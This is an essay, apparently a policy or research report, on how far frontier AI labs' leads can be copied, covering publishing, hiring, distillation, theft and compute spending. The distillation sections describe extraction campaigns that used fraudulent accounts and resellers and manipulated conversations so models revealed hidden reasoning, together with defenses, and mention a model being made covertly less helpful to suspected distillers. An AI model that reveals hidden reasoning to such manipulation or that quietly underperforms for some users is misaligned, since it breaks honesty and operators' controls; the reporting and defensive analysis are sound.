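OpenAI largely stopped publishing its methods in March 2023. Its GPT-4 report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that Google DeepMind had also made research harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The newspaper described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).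 One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

Since mid-2024, another frontier laboratory has usually matched the best model within four months, so a paper embargoed for six months would often come out after rivals had caught up. But secrecy doesn't seem to delay rivals by much. OpenAI hid how it trained o1, and three companies still had comparable models about four months after o1-preview.

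Chinese laboratories publish far more. DeepSeek's R1 paper described the training algorithm (GRPO), the rewards and two approaches that hadn't worked. In September 2025 DeepSeek described a form of attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens with each other, that needs less computation. By the following February Zhipu had built it into GLM-5. Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, citing DeepSeek as a reason. However, Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving toward closed models.

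### People

Employees who move between laboratories bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. The clearest example is Anthropic's founders, who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. New employees can share what they know on their first day, but their employer needs longer to build something with it. Meta's new laboratory, for example, spent nine months rebuilding the company's methods before it released Muse Spark.

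The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's new hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and about eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic was smaller than either and growing quickly, so some imbalance was to be expected. Still, if a third of OpenAI's hires leave within two years, the company can't keep much secret for long.

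Pay tends to draw people toward the richer laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

The law affects how freely people move between employers. A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. California's courts refuse to enforce such clauses, while Massachusetts courts traditionally enforced them. In a 1999 law review article, Ronald Gilson argued that this difference helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the computer industry around Boston. Each employer would have preferred to keep its staff, but the region did better because engineers took their knowledge from firm to firm. California does protect trade secrets, but a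 court can't easily separate a secret from an engineer's general experience.

Later evidence partly supports Gilson. In 2006 Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Outside that industry, people in California changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, but DeepMind's are in London, and English courts will enforce non-compete clauses they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was using six-month clauses for some staff in Britain and year-long clauses for some senior ones, and paying them during that time. A researcher would still have general skills after a year away, but much of what they knew about the latest models would be out of date.

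### Knowing that something works

A laboratory that demonstrates a new ability shows its rivals which problem to work on, even if it reveals nothing else. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outscored every other entrant in a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind outlined the method in a conference talk but didn't publish a full paper or the code until July 2021. By June 2021, about seven months after the contest, academics at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which used ideas from the talk and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

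The Washington group had worked on protein structures for more than twenty years and had come second in the same contest, so few others could have responded as fast. The work also needed little computing compared with a training run like GPT-4's.

Epoch AI notes that a follower would lag behind the leader even if it understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out. If the follower's training run took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve. In practice, followers also have to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the leaders' results.

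### How distillation works

In the strict sense of the term, which dates from a 2015 paper by Google researchers, distillation trains a student model to match all of a teacher's probabilities. For each token, training reduces

−Σ q(v) log p(v)

where q(v) is the probability the teacher gives to a possible next token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 3%. The student then learns the right answer and also that "Sydney" is the most tempting mistake.

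A rival usually can't do this, because companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all of its probabilities. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI makes this point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. The rival sees only the text, so it trains the student to reduce −log p(y) for each token y that the teacher generated. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, applied to better text.

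DeepSeek taught several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models to reason by fine-tuning them on worked solutions from R1's training. Epoch AI's figures show how much each model improved.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
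| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The first row understates the size of R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total. Even the smallest student did well on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions in GPQA. Distillation evidently passes on a way of working through problems more easily than the knowledge that harder questions need.

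DeepSeek found that training a small model on R1's output worked better than using reinforcement learning on it directly. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% when it was trained on R1's output instead. That training used about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base.

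How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that a distilled Qwen model performs as well on GPQA as models pretrained with several times as much compute, and as well on MATH as models pretrained with hundreds of times as much or more. The saving is smaller across a broad range of skills. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation makes compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times.

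### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives the totals and notes that nobody has independently verified them.

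| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning in agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

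Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with that of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and from details attached to the requests. The details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

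In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a given response. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that the scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The three companies named in February don't appear to have replied publicly. After American agencies made similar charges in September, China's Ministry of Commerce called them groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies also used. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

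American companies distill each other's models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert quotes court testimony in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk said AI companies generally distill one another, and when the lawyer pressed him for a yes, he answered "Partly." Lambert thinks the real offense is getting around access controls, and that "jailbreaking" or "abuse" would describe it better. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regard the Chinese distillation campaigns as contractual violations of their terms of service.

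### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of AI development at six Chinese companies. It lists American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out that February, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. These models could have helped with later updates to R1 and V3, but not with the original versions that surprised investors.

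Timing also limits how much Moonshot could have relied on Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported on July 22 that a White House official had accused the company of doing so. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only six weeks earlier. Moonshot could have used its outputs in the last stages of training, but it must have done most of the work on a model as large as K3 before Fable 5 was released.

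*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that distillation matters a great deal, because skilled and fiercely competitive Chinese AI companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they put this much effort into something that brought little benefit. China also has few companies like Scale AI that sell expert training data, so its laboratories must get such data elsewhere. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. CNAS adds that once one company has distilled an American model and released the parameters of its own model, every other Chinese laboratory can learn from that model.

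Lambert thinks distillation helps but isn't crucial. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them for MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, by comparison, came to 20 billion tokens. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have improved their models noticeably, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. The data is also hard to use, because a student model sometimes gets worse when it learns from a particular teacher.

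Lambert mainly argues that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts. A rival model's answers can provide examples of success, but they don't show which of the model's own tendencies lead to mistakes. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute, and the developer has to pay for that itself. CNAS replies that a stronger model can still help by setting problems and grading the attempts, and that good grading matters more as tasks get longer. A program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software has been correctly translated into another programming language takes a capable model. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude this way on any significant scale, because a large training run would be hard to conduct through so many scattered accounts.

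Lambert also believes that a student model can overtake its teacher. He thinks Claude 3.5 Sonnet became better than Claude 3 Opus largely by learning from larger Opus models inside Anthropic. That example is doubtful, since Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic used no larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distillation helps a model. CNAS points out that a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Programming skill may be easier to distill, or Chinese developers may have put more effort into programming because customers pay for it.

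### What laboratories and governments have done

The laboratories have mostly tried to protect their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign that began in early July. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model revealed its hidden reasoning. They did this without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

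OpenAI has since made it much harder to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Its software now discards that reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, so nobody can change the question and then ask the model to explain its earlier thinking. It also checks the commands a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The company also found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries of it, which supports hiding it. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

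Anthropic introduced a similar restriction on editing conversations. The restriction first applied to accounts created from August 31, 2026, and with Claude Fable 5.2 Anthropic extended it to every account that uses the model through its developer interface. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives Anthropic's early estimate that its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. With Fable 5, Anthropic had also begun to make the model less helpful to users who seemed to be developing a competing model, without telling them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

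Another defense is to change the answers themselves, which the three agencies recommend for suspicious accounts. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shows one way to do it. A model normally picks each token according to its probability p. The new method picks according to a score

log p / τ + λΔ

where τ controls how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on that token, which the developer works out with a small stand-in student. The weight λ sets how much quality the teacher gives up to do this harm. In one test where the teacher solved 80% of the problems either way, students trained on ordinary answers reached 62% and students trained on altered ones about 45%, according to a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*. The altered answers looked mostly normal but contained odd fragments of text, so a careful distiller might be able to filter them out.

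Governments have so far issued more warnings than penalties. In April 2026 the White House published a memorandum on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. In October a bipartisan group proposed federal guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). By then Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) repeated the charge that much of China's apparent progress depends on American models.

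If the new defenses work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI say, the next year will provide some of the missing evidence. Chinese models should fall further behind if distillation was the core of their development. But a wider gap would not be conclusive, because American companies are also building data centers faster, which could have the same effect.

### Theft

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied thousands of pages of confidential files between 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into one machine. They would have helped someone build a data center, but there is no public evidence that anyone used them to train a leading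 model.

Outsiders have also broken into at least one laboratory. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

These two cases can't show how common theft is, because a company may not notice a successful theft or may choose not to report it. OpenAI told its staff about the break-in but didn't announce it publicly.

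### Do leaders learn from followers too?

Methods also pass from followers to leaders. Any American laboratory can read DeepSeek's papers, and Lambert notes that NVIDIA trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models.

The equation for the gap between two laboratories shows that the gap depends on which of them publishes. Suppose the leader gains 1.0 points a month from its own research and the follower gains 0.4. If either laboratory publishes its research, the other gains half as many points from it. The follower also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by other means, such as distillation.

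| Who publishes | Leader's gain per month | Follower's gain per month, before other copying | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 point |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3 points |
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6 points |
| Only the follower | 1.2 | 0.4 | 8 points |

The numbers are invented, but the order of the rows stays the same whenever the leader does more research than the follower. When both publish, the gap shrinks but doesn't close, because the leader still benefits fully from its larger research effort. The last row is closest to the situation in 2026, where the American leaders are secretive and the Chinese followers are more open. Chinese laboratories may still gain from publishing, since it attracts staff and customers and lets them learn from each other.

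Epoch AI makes a similar argument about compute. If two laboratories know all the same methods and one has ten times the compute, that laboratory still has ten times the effective compute. Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because a strong model has less to learn from a weak one. But the leader can partly prevent it by keeping its best models for its own researchers or selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory would stop selling access to software developers altogether, because that business is too important.

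## What does a leading laboratory have that rivals cannot easily copy?

Computing power, along with the money and contracts that secure it, is the hardest advantage for rivals to copy. Some developers seem to use compute much more efficiently than others, but there is little evidence that any frontier laboratory has a lasting efficiency advantage over the rest. Early success helped OpenAI and Anthropic raise money for chips, while Google could afford them anyway.

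### Measuring the "secret sauce"

The most direct attempt to measure developer effects comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and an estimate of training compute, based on the usual rule of thumb for parameters and training tokens. They then fitted

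ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. All models from the same period share the same δ, which captures progress that reaches every developer. All models from the same developer share the same ν, the developer effect. Whatever is left over for an individual model goes into ε.

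The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing a developer effect by β converts it into a compute factor:

M = 10^(ν/β)

DeepSeek's effect was 0.282, and 0.282 / 0.789 is 0.357, so its factor is 10^0.357, or 2.3. A small developer would therefore need 2.3 times as much compute to match a DeepSeek model from the same period. The table converts the other effects in the same way. The last column gives a rough 95% range based on the standard errors.

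| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

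These estimates are far too imprecise to rank the frontier laboratories. OpenAI's models could be anywhere from one-fifth to 550 times as efficient as a small developer's. If long experience made a laboratory much more efficient, OpenAI and Google should be well ahead of xAI, which started in 2023. The estimates don't show such a lead, though errors this large could easily hide a moderate one.

Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. This is difficult because the factors overlap. OpenAI's models, for instance, tend to be large, so some of their success could be attributed to either compute or the developer. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, the developer alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if counted first but only 25 if counted after the developer. A Shapley decomposition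 averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives compute 32.5 points and the developer 17.5.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The study's summary gives a range of 14–18% for developer effects, and they reached 34% in one of the smaller samples. The largest share, 47%, was specific to individual models. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Specialization explains some of this gap, but developers may also have trouble repeating their own best results.

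Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The best model from the study's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2%, and the best from its last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. The next table breaks down the difference between the two models.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
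|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Over the whole period, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold.

### Where the study could mislead

The comparison at the frontier probably exaggerates the role of compute. Llama 2 70B was never at the frontier, because GPT-4, a much stronger model, had come out four months earlier. The study also puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, compute grew only 18-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Multiplying log₁₀(18) by 0.79 gives an improvement of 1.0 from compute, against 0.7 from shared progress. Compute would still be the larger factor, but not by much.

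The results for large models suggest the same thing. Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 61 models from major developers trained with the most compute. In that group, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, while shared progress raised them by 0.80. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.80/0.47), or about 50, instead of 7.5. Part of the difference may be an artifact, because errors in the compute estimates make the effect of compute look smaller than it is.

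The study also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. It excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. Including them reduced the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before the large increases in reinforcement learning for o3 and Grok 4. Each developer effect is an average over two and a half years. OpenAI's lead with o1-preview lasted about four months, so even with complete data it might appear as an effect of one or two models rather than of OpenAI.

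The study probably exaggerates developers' efficiency for small models, because it doesn't count the compute spent on teacher models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, so its factor of 60.5 may partly reflect OpenAI's compute. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. According to the study, Minitron matched an older Google model with a fiftieth of the compute, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. But NVIDIA had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as the study counts.

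The totals also exclude the compute used for experiments. If a laboratory finds a better recipe by running hundreds of trials, the study counts the benefit as secret sauce, even though finding it took compute. So the developer effects may partly measure how much each company could spend on research.

### Do better methods favor the largest laboratories?

Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible by removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the Transformer itself,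 the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from methods that help more as training gets bigger. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach the same loss in small runs, and about a twenty-ninth in larger ones. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that switching to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360, still well short of 22,000. For a tiny model, the total was only about 20.

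Methods like these give the largest gains to the laboratories with the most compute. Suppose the gain from a new method is proportional to C^0.2, where C is a laboratory's compute and the exponent is chosen only for illustration. A laboratory with ten times the compute of a rival then gains 1.6 times as much from the method, so a tenfold gap in compute becomes a sixteenfold gap in effective compute.

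But this calculation measures both laboratories against the old method. Once every competitor uses Transformers, the Transformer gives no one an advantage, and the gap between two laboratories is their gap in compute. Rich laboratories may have a more lasting advantage in finding new methods. An improvement that helps only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so a laboratory with few chips may reject it. Khatri and colleagues found a similar problem in reinforcement learning.

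The main weakness of the study is its small scale. Its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and a slight error in the measured trend would become very large when extrapolated to the size of a 2023 model. Ho accepted most of the argument but objected to extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Other critics pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot use dozens of methods that the experiments didn't test. Gundlach replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to 2023.

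### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. To make up for a gap like this through efficiency, the poorer laboratory has to gain more from better methods than the richer one does, which Epoch AI doubts it can do.

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a laboratory with more compute can try more ideas and test them at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the discoveries needed that much compute. Still, having few chips gives researchers a reason to look for savings, and a smaller laboratory can take more risks because it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek developed GRPO in this kind of environment.

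Copying rivals helps poorer laboratories, but probably not enough to make up for having much less compute. Epoch AI cites a study of ordinary companies in which a 10% increase in research by firms working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. That isn't directly comparable, but it gives little reason to think that rivals' research could make up for having only a tenth of the compute. Distillation might make the gap several times smaller. Epoch AI concludes that poorer laboratories probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

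At the estimated growth rates, a laboratory with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute would reach the leader's present level in about ten months. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 in about 19 months, or 3.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1 times a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If distillation and other copying cut the gap to threefold, catching up would take about five months, which is close to the measured lag of open-weight models.

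The two growth rates come from different sets of models, so this match could be partly luck. If the match is real, it would explain why followers have stayed within about half a year of the frontier without catching up.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on the work. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare two developers whose effective compute grows by factors of b and a each year, where b is larger. After t years the gap in performance is

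P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

where P gives the performance for a certain amount of compute and C₀ is what both developers started with. If P has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, both developers approach it and the gap shrinks to nothing. But if P rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap is proportional to t × log(b/a), so it grows every year.

A company that uses AI to sort invoices has little reason to pay for a better model once a cheap one makes almost no mistakes, but a company that wants AI to complete the longest possible software projects will keep preferring the leader. Even for sorting invoices, a customer might keep paying for more reliability if every error is expensive. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from the Chinchilla results that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

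### Does early success bring compute?

If compute is the main advantage, being first has a lasting benefit only if early success helps pay for chips. OpenAI's early success clearly did. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, after GPT-2 but before GPT-3, and reportedly another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, against $13 billion of revenue, so investors had to cover much of the difference. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute.

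Anthropic raised more money as its revenue grew. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the company raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, when its annualized revenue was just over $5 billion. By February 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $14 billion, and it raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that its latest valuation was $965 billion.

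Anthropic went public on November 19. The offering and a private placement together raised $107 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion.

Both companies have promised most of this money, and much more, to suppliers. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes a July increase in OpenAI's projections. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a higher figure from a private presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal, though this figure may also cover more kinds of infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments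 Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarizes the commitments in Anthropic's filings. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for both companies.

| What the figure covers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company's projected spending on compute to 2030 | $750 billion, or $856 billion with infrastructure | – |
| Purchase and lease commitments, to 2045 | – | $900.9 billion (up from $895.4 billion a week earlier) |
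| Part of those commitments expected before the end of 2030 | – | $451.6 billion |
| Signed compute contracts at face value | $730.4 billion | $671.5 billion |

OpenAI plans to spend considerably more on compute than Anthropic over the period to 2030. Anthropic's contract total is larger, at $895 billion compared with OpenAI's $750 billion, but it covers fifteen more years. The contract totals include maximum amounts that the companies may never use.

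Reserving chips early can save a laboratory money, which fits Lieberman and Montgomery's point about securing scarce assets early. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies this spending as the reason that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss.

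But a laboratory can also rent chips from a rival. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX owns xAI, which had trained some of the largest models of 2025. A year later, Anthropic had better models, and the lead in chips had not kept xAI at the frontier.

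Large contracts are also a burden for a company that loses its lead. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave some of them if a supplier fails to deliver. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, are free to go elsewhere. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, to make sure it can pay. If he is right about the risk, a laboratory that buys too much in a good year could end up worse off than one that never led.

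A company can also pay for compute with money from other businesses, as Google does. Advertising and cloud computing had made Google rich before there was demand for chatbots, and it kept spending heavily on data centers in 2026, even though its best released model was behind for months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that in June Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Investors might have given OpenAI or Anthropic less money after a similar year. Google also invests in Anthropic and rents it chips, as do Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

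Success therefore brought compute to companies that couldn't otherwise have paid for it, but the success didn't have to come early. Anthropic raised its largest sums more than five years after GPT-3, when its products were selling well. Pejic argues that OpenAI, which was first with both GPT-3 and ChatGPT, now has a harder time raising new capital than Anthropic, partly because its operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times as large. He concludes that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google. That seems premature, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with the world's best model. Pejic also assumes that money often turns "linearly" into better models, but the scaling laws describe steeply diminishing returns, and Meta's and Google's bad years show that a company can spend heavily and still fall behind.

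### Experience, data and training environments

Some useful knowledge is hard to write down, such as how to keep a huge training run going when chips fail. Meta's team had to restart OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in about two months because of hardware failures, but Meta published its log of the run, so other developers could learn from it. Less is public about Anthropic's software for dividing work among different companies' chips, which Anthropic says in its prospectus took "years of significant investment to build". Forlini reports that the software lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. A newcomer could presumably build something similar, but not in a few months.

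Private data is harder to assess because laboratories rarely describe it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which most older public web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although its researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that title is right, a laboratory's private methods for choosing and writing training text could be worth more than its algorithms. Some private data is just expensive to collect. Court records show that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, and any rival with enough money could do the same.

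Reinforcement learning needs environments, meaning simulated tasks with a way to score the result. One might be a copy of a software project with a known bug and tests that pass only when the model has fixed it. Epoch AI thinks a follower has to build such environments and run the training itself, since distillation can't replace either. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. But several startups build environments for sale, sometimes to more than one laboratory, so a late entrant with enough money can buy many of them.

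## Do customers and revenue stay with the first mover?

ChatGPT has had the largest consumer audience of any chatbot for four years, though its share is shrinking. OpenAI has lost its lead among businesses, which now spend far more with Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI.

### ChatGPT's audience

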